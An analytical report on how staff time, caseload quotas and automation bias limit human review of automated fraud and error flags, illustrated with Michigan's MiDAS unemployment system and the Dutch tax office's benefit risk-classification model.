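# Caseload quotas, time pressure and nominal human review of automated flags

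## How staff time limits the review of automated flags

Public agencies that pay benefits, collect taxes or issue visas use computer systems to flag cases that may contain an error, an overpayment or fraud. An automated flag may be a match (payroll records show wages that a claimant did not report), a score (a statistical model rates an application as high risk) or an alert (several claims name the same bank account). Some of these systems use machine learning, and many only apply fixed rules. A flag is a reason to look at a case but does not establish that anyone did something wrong, and agencies often say that an official checks it before anyone loses money.

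The value of that assurance depends partly on how much time the official has for each case. Staff cuts, processing targets and backlogs can reduce that time, and a common complaint is that review has shrunk to seconds per case. Testing whether this is true of a particular agency requires defining a few terms, doing some arithmetic and deciding what would count as evidence.

### What a check involves

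To check a payroll match properly, an officer opens the file and reads what the claimant reported. She compares sources, because the wages may belong to another period or to someone with a similar name. If the records still conflict, she contacts the claimant or the employer and waits for an answer. Then she decides and records reasons that a colleague or a court could follow.

*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study of risk selection tools in Dutch public bodies, describes a check in which an inspector receives a case from the system, reads the inspection history and administrative records, and then visits the home. A fine follows only if the inspector establishes a violation.

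The time needed to check a flag depends on the kind of mistake behind it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives two examples. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like a sign of fraud, but a person would quickly recognise the typo. An address field may be empty because someone lives at a protected address, and the officer may have to contact them to find out. That would probably take more than two minutes.

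Meaningful review is a check by a person who has the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome. Nominal review is a step in which a person formally approves or handles a flag without examining the case closely enough to tell whether the flag is wrong. One official told Drouen and colleagues that human involvement can mean only initialling a decision, in which case staff still just do what the computer decides. Nearly all the organisations in that study regarded human involvement as a given. However, the researchers relied on a survey and on group discussions with eleven organisations, and did not themselves examine how the tools worked in practice.

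*Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes nominal review in hiring. In its case study, an employer uses software to score job applicants, and a manager is trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on candidates the software rates green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. Whether review is nominal therefore depends on the individual case, since the same manager can review one applicant meaningfully and another nominally.

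Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found seven that call for "meaningful" human input, none of which defines the term precisely. From these, he identified three components of meaningful input: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm's output. Time is not a separate component, but reviewers need it for the third.

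### Minutes per case

The time available for each flag follows from a simple identity:

minutes available per case = staff × productive minutes per officer ÷ flagged cases

Productive minutes are the working time left for casework after leave, meetings and training. In a hypothetical office, 10 officers each do 6 hours of casework a day on 220 days a year, which gives 792,000 productive minutes. If the computer produces 20,000 flags a year, the officers can spend about 40 minutes on each, which is enough to read a file and make a phone call. If the agency connects a new data source and the computer produces 400,000 flags a year, the same officers, working as hard as before, can spend about 2 minutes on each. The office would need about 200 officers to get back to 40 minutes per flag.

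The result is an average. The office could spend 40 minutes on each of the 10,000 most serious of its 400,000 flags, which would leave about one minute for each of the others. It is also the most time officers can spend per flag on average, since they may spend less time than they have. Even in the same office in the same week, it can differ from the time standard, which is the number of minutes management allots to a type of task, and both can differ from review time, which is what an officer actually spends on one flagged case.

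Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that human review can never keep up with automated volume, and that an agency with enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own would not need the automation. But the number of flags per officer matters more than the presence of automation. The argument is strong against a system that decides every case and leaves people to approve the results. It is weaker against one that searches a million records and flags 20,000, because officers could not do that search themselves and still have 40 minutes to review each flag.

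### Four ways to balance the identity

An agency with more flags than its staff can check has four options, which it can combine.

An agency with limited staff can review fewer cases by ranking the flags and leaving the lower ones unreviewed. Several of the Dutch bodies in the study by Drouen and colleagues use risk selection to decide where limited staff should look. Each reviewed case can still get a full check, but some real errors and frauds go unexamined. This approach avoids harming citizens only if an unreviewed flag has no effect of its own. If the system withholds payment until somebody clears the flag, leaving it unreviewed penalizes the citizen.

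An agency can spend less time on each case. Little changes from the outside, because every flag still has an official's name against it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that the less time an assessor has for a decision, the less meaningful the intervention becomes, but that there is no ideal amount of time because so much depends on context.

An organisation short of staff time can remove the reviewer. This is usually called auto-adjudication, in which the system issues a formal decision and no person decides the case, so minutes per case no longer matter. Checking a sample still leaves the other cases without a reviewer. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ADM is automated decision-making), the ICO considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient for this reason.

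Finally, the agency can shift the checking to citizens by sending letters that ask them to prove the flags wrong. Officers then look only at the cases of those who reply. If one in ten of the 400,000 people replies, the invented office has about 20 minutes for each reply, and its figures look adequate again. But not replying is poor evidence of guilt. Green similarly argues that many people lack the means or the knowledge to use their right to ask for human review after an automated decision.

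An agency short of staff can let flags pile up, but it eventually has to decide how to handle them. Michigan's unemployment agency removed the reviewer, while the Dutch tax office limited the number of cases its staff reviewed. Evidence of a staff shortage therefore does not show that reviewers hurried, because the agency may have had no reviewers, or a few who took their time.

### Where the pressure comes from

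Staff cuts, backlogs and processing targets often arrive together, but they affect the time available per flag in different ways. Staff cuts reduce the total minutes. If five of the ten officers leave, the original 20,000 flags get about 20 minutes each. A backlog, meaning cases the agency should already have finished, increases the number of cases. If all ten officers stay but management wants 60,000 old flags cleared within the year along with the 20,000 new ones, each flag gets about 10 minutes.

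A processing target, or caseload quota, is the number of cases that a worker, team or agency has to finish in a period. It can shorten reviews even where there is plenty of capacity. An officer who spends 40 minutes on each case finishes nine a day. If management demands thirty, the average review cannot exceed 12 minutes, and the ten officers get through the year's 20,000 flags in about 67 working days. Hiring more people would not lengthen reviews if each officer still had to finish thirty cases a day. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens names required daily numbers and targets as reasons why assessors may not have, or may not take, enough time.

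A quota can also protect the time reviewers have for each case, if it sets a maximum caseload rather than a minimum. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment tool from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload for each operator's shift. Knowing only that an agency had quotas therefore does little to show whether they protected or reduced the time for each case.

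### Automation bias as a rival explanation

Even a reviewer with an hour for every case can approve a wrong flag because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. Green reports two forms from the research literature. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice although it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. For example, a reviewer might approve a false fraud flag even though a payslip in the file clears the person flagged.

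Wrong automated suggestions can mislead specialists too. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. Because the experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, a lack of time is not needed to explain the fall.

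Haste and automation bias can each lead a reviewer to approve a mistaken flag, and they can occur together, but they call for different remedies. Giving reviewers more time should help them catch errors they miss through haste. More time alone may do little about automation bias, and the agency would do better to change what the screen shows first or have officers judge some cases before they see the computer's output.

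### What counts as evidence of haste

Few agencies publish how long their reviewers take, so most claims about review time rest on something less direct. The kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest, are these:

1. Logged review time. Software records when an officer opened and closed each case. This comes closest to measurement, though a log may count a coffee break as review or miss a phone call. The EDPS checklist includes measuring operators' average reaction time.

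2. Written time standards. A manual or staffing model with an allotment of 12 minutes per case is good evidence of what management planned for. Officers may still take longer, or finish in three.

3. Times implied by volumes. Anyone with staff numbers and case counts can apply the capacity identity. The answer is only as good as the assumptions about productive hours and other duties, and it misleads badly if some of the flags never reached a person.

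4. Staff testimony. Workers can explain which steps they drop and why, which no log reveals, but they seldom supply a reliable duration. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of a US child-welfare agency, 16 participants (80 percent) said that organisational constraints, such as limited time because of high caseloads, kept them from using algorithms as intended. That is good evidence of pressure and gives no number of minutes.

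5. Override rates. The override rate is the share of flags or recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. It is often the only figure available, and it contains no information about time.

The list excludes unsupported assertions. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that somebody looks over an automated decision for "three to five seconds" (openparliament.ca). The witness was describing a general practice of rubber-stamping and cited no measurement from any agency. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes a figure of a "few seconds" per decision, which comes from research on social network moderators, whose task is very different from checking a benefit claim.

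Override rates come last because many different situations produce the same rate. Suppose that reviewers in two offices reject 5 percent of flags. In one office, 5 percent of the flags are wrong and the reviewers catch all of them. In the other, 40 percent are wrong and the reviewers miss seven in eight of those.

Officers may miss a mistaken flag even when they have enough time to review it. They may trust the system too much, which is known as automation bias, or the file may contain only the data the computer already used and so not reveal the mistake. EDPS adds that operators may hold back from overriding the system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

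A high override rate does not show that human review is working well either. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants, and that this raised detention rates. The judges had real discretion, but in his reading they typically made outcomes worse when they used it.

An override rate becomes informative when compared with an independent estimate of how many flags were wrong, such as one from a careful recheck of a random sample. Appeals can also help, though they leave out people who never appeal. A more direct test is to plant errors. The EDPS checklist includes regular exercises in which an agency inserts false anomalies and records how accurately and quickly operators respond. If the agency also varied the caseload in these exercises, it could see whether its reviewers miss errors because they are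 rushed or would miss them anyway.

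## Michigan's unemployment fraud findings, 2011–2017

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find and punish fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from those months and reversed about 70 percent of them. The computer had resolved nearly two-thirds of the findings without a human reviewer, so Michigan is mainly a case of an agency removing human review. It also offers some evidence of how well human review worked, because the agency reversed 44 percent of the remaining findings, which it had referred to an investigator.

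### Why the agency automated

The agency entered the decade with a heavy caseload and a large debt. Pluta (2011), in *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, reported that unemployment in Michigan had risen above 14 percent and that the state had borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to pay claims. In March 2011 the state's Auditor General estimated that mistakes and fraud had cost taxpayers $260 million. The auditors faulted the agency for failing to recover overpayments and for missing frauds that would have carried big fines. The agency disputed some of the cases the auditors called fraud. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, adds that the agency had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years, and that the state cut $3 billion of spending between 2009 and 2011.

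In 2011 Michigan's unemployment agency and private contractors began to develop new software. The agency wanted to automate decisions in as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

Saving staff time was one motive for automation. CSG Government Solutions, the contractor that managed the project, also recommended it partly because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they considered too punitive. The quotation is from *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five former claimants. On this reasoning, hiring more reviewers would not have helped, because CSG saw reviewers' leniency as part of the problem.

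The role of staff cuts is less clear. Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. He did not say how many jobs it replaced or when, so it is unclear from his account whether layoffs came before or after the launch.

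The evidence of strain is better for the period once the system was running. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* (2017), a Detroit Free Press article carried by Government Technology, describes two CSG reports from 2014 that the newspaper obtained. In May 2014 two employees were working through the earned-income cases carried over from the old mainframe. In September, tasks from carried-over cases made up 33 percent of the agency's workload, and CSG expected the backlog to continue.

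### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

According to the district court, MiDAS compared the wages employers reported for each quarter with the benefits the agency had paid. If someone had received both in the same quarter, MiDAS flagged the case as potential fraud.

A person can honestly work for some of a quarter's 13 weeks and claim benefits for others, so the agency asked employers to break wages down by week. When an employer did not, MiDAS divided the quarter's total equally among the 13 weeks, a method called income spreading. Suppose a woman earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven. Income spreading would assign her $300 of wages in every week, so she would appear to have hidden earnings in all seven weeks of her claim.

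MiDAS then generated a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, three of which led to a finding of intentional fraud even if she had denied intent in the first: that she needed the money, that someone else had certified for her, or that someone else had filed her claim. A claimant whose daughter had filled in the form for her could therefore be found to have committed fraud because she answered truthfully.

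Claimants had 10 days to reply if they corresponded online and 14 if they used paper, and failure to reply counted as fraud. Online claimants received an email that told them to check their accounts but did not mention eligibility or fraud. Because MiDAS searched six years of past claims, many recipients no longer drew benefits. Mail often came back as undeliverable, but MiDAS kept sending letters to the same addresses.

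After a finding of fraud by default, MiDAS issued notices demanding repayment of the benefits and a penalty. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment, and the debt grew by 1 percent a month. A claimant who did not appeal within 30 days received a demand for payment. If she did not pay, MiDAS requested interception of her state and federal tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish her wages.

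Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five plaintiffs, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. An examiner had looked at her file in May 2014, after a former employer said she had quit, and had opened a fraud case. She did not answer the questionnaire, although she conceded that the documents were in her online account, which someone checked 22 times in the following year. The agency then found her guilty because she had not responded, even though an examiner had handled the file.

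According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested online in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while the protest was unresolved. When it finally considered the information he had submitted, it concluded that he had been eligible, declared its decisions void and returned the money.

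### What the staff did

Employees could carry out almost any stage of a case, except generating the questionnaire. An agency employee testified that MiDAS recorded who had moved a case from one stage to the next and used the word "batch" to mark stages the computer had completed. Some of the manual work was clerical, such as clicking on a screen to indicate that no reply had arrived from a claimant who used paper.

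Staff could also make the fraud finding themselves, but they used the same logic trees as the computer, which were chains of if-then rules that turned an answer, or the lack of one, into a result. The district court noted that the plaintiffs at first alleged that the agency hardly ever used human review. They later dropped that claim and argued that human oversight was "cursory at best".

The logic trees are enough to explain the wrong results without the haste that "cursory" suggests. An examiner who had to treat silence as fraud would reach the same wrong result in an hour as in a minute. She may have had time for meaningful review but lacked the authority to decide otherwise. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended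 against the fraud logic trees and that his advice was not followed.

The file was often incomplete as well. The Free Press article in Government Technology describes records that the agency lost or corrupted when it moved data to MiDAS. In April 2014 a judge threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, after an agency representative confirmed that he had accurately reported quitting his job. In another case, the agency scanned a claimant's faxed form into a separate archive, where MiDAS could not read it. An examiner who relied on MiDAS alone would have missed that form no matter how long she spent on the case.

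### The agency's reviews of its own findings

The first large re-examination became public in December 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the agency had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that 93 percent of those it had since reviewed were wrong. That percentage is based on only 22,427 reviewed cases, and the state found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

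The computer had adjudicated those cases automatically. The agency then reviewed roughly 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part, and published interim figures in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Its final count, published that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered findings against 49,910 people. The overall number of reversals comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

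| Review | Findings re-examined | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016, auto-adjudicated | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| May 2017 (interim), some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, resolved by computer | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| August 2017, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| August 2017, total | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

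The two approximate counts follow from rounded percentages. The final review left out 4,955 fraud cases that claimants had already resolved through appeals.

The 93 percent figure is correct for the cases it covers, but it overstates the error rate for all the findings. The first batch of 22,427 cases was probably not typical even of the automated findings. If all of those cases are among the 40,195 in the final count, the agency reversed only about 74 percent of the rest.

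It is also unclear which findings count as automated. In May 2017 the agency described a little over 20,000 cases as auto-adjudicated, but in August it said the computer had resolved 40,195. In litigation it estimated that only about 14.8 percent of findings potentially resulted from what the plaintiffs called auto-adjudication. The figures most likely differ because cases passed through several stages, so a case opened by an employee and decided by the computer could be counted either way. The August figure is probably closest to the number of findings that no person decided, though the agency did not define its categories precisely.

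### Why 44 against 85 percent does not measure the value of a reviewer

The lower error rate in cases referred to investigators suggests that human involvement helped, since an investigator could notice an explanation that the logic trees ignored. It does not show that investigators cut the error rate in half, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. If it referred mostly cases in which the claimant had replied or an employer had supplied details, those cases would have contained better evidence from the start.

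The agency's review method also widened the gap. According to the district court, the examiners overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to respond. The U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programs, had reported that most of the intentional misrepresentation cases it reviewed were auto-adjudicated because the claimant had not responded. Some of these people may have committed fraud, but the examiners reversed those findings too, which would have raised the reversal rate of the computer-resolved group in particular.

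A reversal meant that the fraud finding could not stand, but the claimant had not always been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. A wrong fraud finding was still serious, because the penalty was four times the overpayment.

The interim figures show more about what went wrong when staff were involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72 percent of the reversals in these figures to averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Examiners reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not cooperate. In another 15 percent of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5 percent, the information was already on file but had arrived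 after the decision.

Without the wage-averaging cases, reversals fall from 47.5 percent of the re-examined findings to about 13 percent. The main cause of error in the staff-handled cases was therefore a bad rule, and more time per case would have fixed it only if staff had used that time to get the weekly wages from the employer. A lack of time is more likely to have caused harm in the 15 percent, since contacting a claimant takes longer than reading a screen. But the agency did not say whether the original investigator in those cases had been too busy to call, had tried and failed, or had seen no need.

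### The 2016 audits and the missing review times

In 2016, the Auditor General published two audits that bear on MiDAS. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) covered the first, from February. Judges had affirmed the agency's decision in 8 percent of appeals against fraud findings, and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the decision in the rest. The agency won only 21 percent of appeals that did not concern fraud.

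People who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not, but 8 percent is still very low. That fits Gray's account of hearings, in which the agency often conceded that it had no evidence of fraud.

The February audit also documented a backlog of appeals waiting for a judge. The backlog was already growing in June 2013, before MiDAS went live, and peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. It lengthened the wait for claimants who contested a decision, but the appeal figures do not measure how many flags were waiting for agency staff. In its reply, the agency generally accepted the findings and said it had introduced systematic training for staff.

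The second audit, from April, dealt more directly with the quality of review. According to the district court's summary, the auditors found that the agency needed to do more to obtain and consider supporting information before finding that a claimant had made false statements, and to give claimants the facts and its reasons. They classed this as a material condition, their most serious category, and put the agency's poor handling of returned mail in a lower category.

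The audit findings that FOX 17 and the court describe do not include review times, and the agency's two reports on its re-examination do not give minutes per case. The published volumes don't allow a useful estimate either without the number of investigators and their other duties. The 22,589 findings referred to an investigator arose over about 22 months, or roughly 1,000 a month. Ten investigators working on nothing else, with six hours of casework a day for 220 days a year, would have had about an hour for each case, while two would have had about 13 minutes. Both figures are guesses, and a claim that Michigan's staff spent seconds on each finding would have even less support.

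### The human check after August 2015

In April 2015 a group of claimants sued state officials in federal court over the fraud findings. The agency switched off auto-adjudication of fraud that August. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that she gave the order because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

She did not accept that the practice had been unlawful. In September a Department of Labor official told her that every fraud finding required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations first, and that an automated system could not make the decision. According to the district court, she replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. The department's formal report in November concluded that the agency had violated federal law, in part by finding intentional misrepresentation without having staff assess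 credibility and intent.

From then on the agency maintained that people decided fraud cases. Its spokesman, Dave Murray, told Michigan Public in December 2016 that trained staff investigated, reviewed and decided every case, and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information.

Lawyers for claimants doubted that staff review had fixed the problem. In Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016), John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal nonprofit in Detroit, said that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". He had seen dozens of hearings at which the person who had signed off on the finding told the judge that there was no basis for fraud. David Blanchard, another lawyer, told Metro Times that individuals were now applying many of the old abusive standards instead of a computer. The state argued in court that staff review had made the claimants' lawsuit moot.

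Philo's account is good evidence of nominal review, since an official who signs a finding and then cannot explain it has probably not examined the case. It is weaker evidence about the period after August 2015, because appeals were backlogged and some of the hearings he described may have concerned older findings. The same report does include one newer case, that of Blanche Jackson, whom the agency accused of fraud in 2016. She appealed and won but still received a $4,000 bill. Murray described a procedure but gave no figures on how often staff rejected a flag.

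A careful recheck of later findings could have resolved the dispute, but the agency re-examined only cases up to August 2015. The closest later figure in its August 2017 release is the 41 percent of appealed decisions that judges reversed or modified in the year to September 2016. That figure covers every kind of dispute, so it does not isolate fraud findings made by staff.

### Reforms and settlement

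The 2015 lawsuit ended in February 2017 when the agency agreed to review its earlier fraud findings. By August the agency was refunding $20.8 million. It had also set up an investigations division, begun rewriting its letters to claimants and brought in outside experts to examine MiDAS and its procedures. State lawmakers had voted in December 2016 to put the changes to fraud decisions into law. The maximum repayment is now 1.5 times the benefits received, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud* page. Cahoo had faced a demand for five times the benefits she received, including the benefits themselves.

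Refunds did not compensate people for what they had lost while the agency held their money. Bauserman had filed a separate class action in September 2015. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million to settle the case, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, and Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people would share the money.

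## The Dutch tax office's benefit checks and fraud teams, 2013–2023

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax office used a statistical model to pick out benefit claims that might contain errors. An employee then decided each one, whereas Michigan's agency had let its computer make most fraud findings. The Dutch office matched the number of files to the staff it had. Its fraud teams, which worked mainly from tips and other reports, were less careful, and in some of their cases payments stopped on the day an employee recorded the suspicion.

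The office's benefits directorate, Toeslagen, helps people pay for rent, health insurance, childcare and the cost of raising children. It pays in advance based on what claimants report and settles the final amount later, so a mistake in a claim can leave the claimant in debt. In April 2013 it emerged that a group of Bulgarians had used false addresses to claim rent and health benefits on a large scale, and benefit fraud became a political priority. In the following years the office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay their childcare benefit. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

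### How the model picked files

State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen explained the tax office's risk classification model to parliament in a November 2021 letter (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). The office used the model only for rent and childcare benefits, from April 2013 to November 2019.

Each month, before payment, the benefits system drafted decisions from the data it held on each claimant. The model scored each draft from 0 to 1, with scores near 1 indicating a high risk of error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2.

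The score combined indicators such as income, existing benefit debts and the distance between a family's home and its childcare. The model learned each indicator's weight from thousands of claims that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a ministry analysis from April 2022, gives the example of a rent divisible by ten. Rents are often exact to the cent, so a round number might mean that the claimant had not copied it from the contract. Such rents appeared in 42 percent of the claims selected for review and 6 percent of all claims.

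The model also used nationality until 2018 for childcare benefit and 2019 for rent benefit. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The people selected were much poorer than other claimants. For childcare benefit, their average income was €14,948, compared with €38,485 among all claimants, and 23 percent had a partner, compared with 86 percent of all claimants.

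The office took the drafts with the highest scores, removed any that would interfere with a pending objection or complaint, and sent the rest to its reviewers. A person with a new claim got no money until a reviewer had finished, which sometimes took months. Someone who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount, but the office withheld any increase. The reviewer compared the claim with the legal requirements, asked for documents if something looked wrong, and then decided on the claim.

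### Rationing by staff capacity

According to Van Huffelen, the office based the number of files on how many staff were available, to keep payment delays as short as possible. When few reviewers were free, they received only the drafts with the highest scores.

The office rations cases. If reviewers leave, it selects fewer files, and each can get as much time as before. The drafts it no longer selects go through automatically, so those claimants are paid on time. The burden falls on the claimants the model selects, because selection delays their payments.

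The tax office rationed checks on tax returns in the same way. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration making good progress with risk models* (2019), the office found about one million potential errors in returns each year, and inspectors checked 350,000 of them. Staff capacity determined that number. The auditors criticised the office for not weighing the cost of more staff against the revenue that more checks would bring in.

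Matching the number of files to the number of staff does not prove that reviewers had enough time, because the office had to assume how long each file would take. If it allowed 15 minutes for a check that properly takes an hour, every reviewer would have had to hurry. Van Huffelen's letter gives neither the number of reviewers nor the time planned per file.

The number of reviews alone does not show how much time reviewers had for each file. According to the ministry's analysis, there were about 92,000 manual reviews of 79,000 people from 2014 to 2019, or roughly 1,300 reviews a month. About 66,000 concerned rent benefit and 26,000 childcare benefit. Assuming 6 hours of casework a day on 220 days a year, 20 reviewers working on nothing else would have had about 100 minutes for each file, and five would have had about 25, though both staffing numbers are guesses.

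The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to work on a growing backlog of objections and complaints. This reduced the number of checks to zero, and nothing in this account suggests that the office asked reviewers to check the same number of files faster. The directorate's managers did not end the model's use for good until July 2020, when they did so because it did not meet the requirements of European data protection law.

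### Reviewing without the score

Van Huffelen also told parliament that the reviewers knew neither a file's risk score nor the reason for its selection. This should reduce automation bias, because reviewers cannot defer to a score they have not seen. They may still have known that a computer had flagged the claim as suspect, since the benefits system recorded these assignments under the heading "high risk".

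The separation was not complete either. According to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the office added scores to the assessments of a screening team that looked at possible abuse. That team could pass the information on to the fraud teams and to staff doing manual reviews under intensive supervision. The ministry does not say how often a score reached a reviewer this way.

Hiding the reason for a flag slows the review, because a reviewer who doesn't know that the rent looks odd has to go through the whole claim instead of starting with the rental contract. The Court of Audit found a similar problem with a model for income tax returns. The model could not indicate where the error was, so inspectors still had to check the returns in detail by hand.

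In September 2021 the benefits directorate decided to test a new selection method on 500 rent benefit claims. Unlike earlier reviewers, those in this pilot knew why the system had selected a claim and told the claimant. The directorate aimed to take up each case within a month.

### What reviewers did with the files

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits directorate, compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks. Employees who had not worked on the model's cases recorded which steps the original reviewers had taken, and two professors supervised the design and the results.

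The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable because staff had often checked those claimants shortly before and still had their papers. The comparison group for childcare benefit consisted of large claims, which the office regarded as riskier.

| Step recorded in the file | Childcare, selected by model | Childcare, large claims | Rent, selected by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files examined | 600 | 600 | 600 |
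| Letter asking for information | 448 | 499 | 423 |
| No reply, or an incomplete one | 221 | 197 | 186 |
| Reminder sent afterwards | 71 | 14 | 44 |
| Phone contact with claimant or third party | 96 | 77 | 44 |
| Written report of the review | 561 | 558 | 582 |

Reviewers did some work on the cases the model selected. They wrote to the claimant in most of them and wrote a report in 95 percent. But when a claimant did not answer fully, they sent a reminder in only 115 of 407 cases. They phoned the claimant or a third party in 140 of the 1,200 files.

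The study examined 100 files that the model had selected and that ended with the office stopping childcare benefit. Reviewers had asked for information in 92 and received no reply or an incomplete one in 88. They sent a reminder in only six of those 88. Yet 99 of the 100 files contained a written report. Thirty of the claimants later objected or asked for a revision, and 21 of them succeeded.

Dutch law required the office to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before stopping a benefit. In some work processes, staff instead sent a single letter that both stopped the payment and reminded the claimant. This procedure explains part of the harm, even if no individual reviewer rushed. As under Michigan's fraud rules, claimants who did not respond received a decision against them. Reminders were missing even more often in the comparison group, so the model did not cause the problem.

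Reviewers may still have been rushed. Following up on an unanswered letter means reopening the file weeks later, and a reviewer with too many files might skip this step. The study cannot show whether this happened because it recorded the steps but not how long they took.

Claimants who answered could also lose money. Van Huffelen acknowledged that the office sometimes failed to register documents properly or lost them, and then wrongly reduced the benefit. As with Michigan's misfiled fax, more time with the file would not have helped the reviewer.

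The office reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the nearly 93,000 reviews in the study's updated count. This share does not measure the model's accuracy, since some of those decisions resulted from missing paperwork. It is also weak evidence of whether reviewers merely followed the model, because they were given no score or recommendation. Claimants filed 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals, but these low numbers do not show that the other decisions were right.

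Wrong decisions may also have fed back into the model, because the office trained later versions on files that the model had selected and staff had reviewed. If staff recorded a claim as incorrect because documents were missing, the model could have learned to select people who struggle with paperwork. Van Huffelen reported no test of this.

The directorate concluded there was no indication that reviewers treated the model's cases more harshly than other cases. That conclusion is reasonable, but it only compares the two groups. The researchers deliberately did not judge whether any decision was right, so the study gives no error rate, and checks of the other cases could have been just as poor.

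Claimants whom the office labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence could lose the right to a personal repayment plan. The office applied this label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases the model had selected. During some periods, a debt above a certain amount was enough for the label. In those cases, staff did not have to consider what the claimant had intended, so more time per file would have made no difference.

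### Targets and group-wide stops

From 2013 the fraud teams had financial targets, under a business case that required enforcement to pay for itself. The Ministry of Finance later said it had found no sign that the tax office judged individual employees on the money they recovered.

A team that has to cover its costs gains nothing from a file it clears. A financial target can therefore favour a finding against the claimant however long the review takes, even if no manager mentions the target in an appraisal. Unlike a caseload quota, a financial target does not limit the time per file, since a team can meet it with a few large cases that it investigates for weeks.

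It also favours cases with many claimants. The tax office's Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) looked for intermediaries that might be organising fraud. In the best-known case, CAF 11, parents used the same childminding agency, and the office stopped their childcare benefit before assessing their individual claims. In *Aanvullende Analyse CAF zaken* (2020), the office's compensation unit, Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen, examined other cases for the same kind of prejudice against a whole group.

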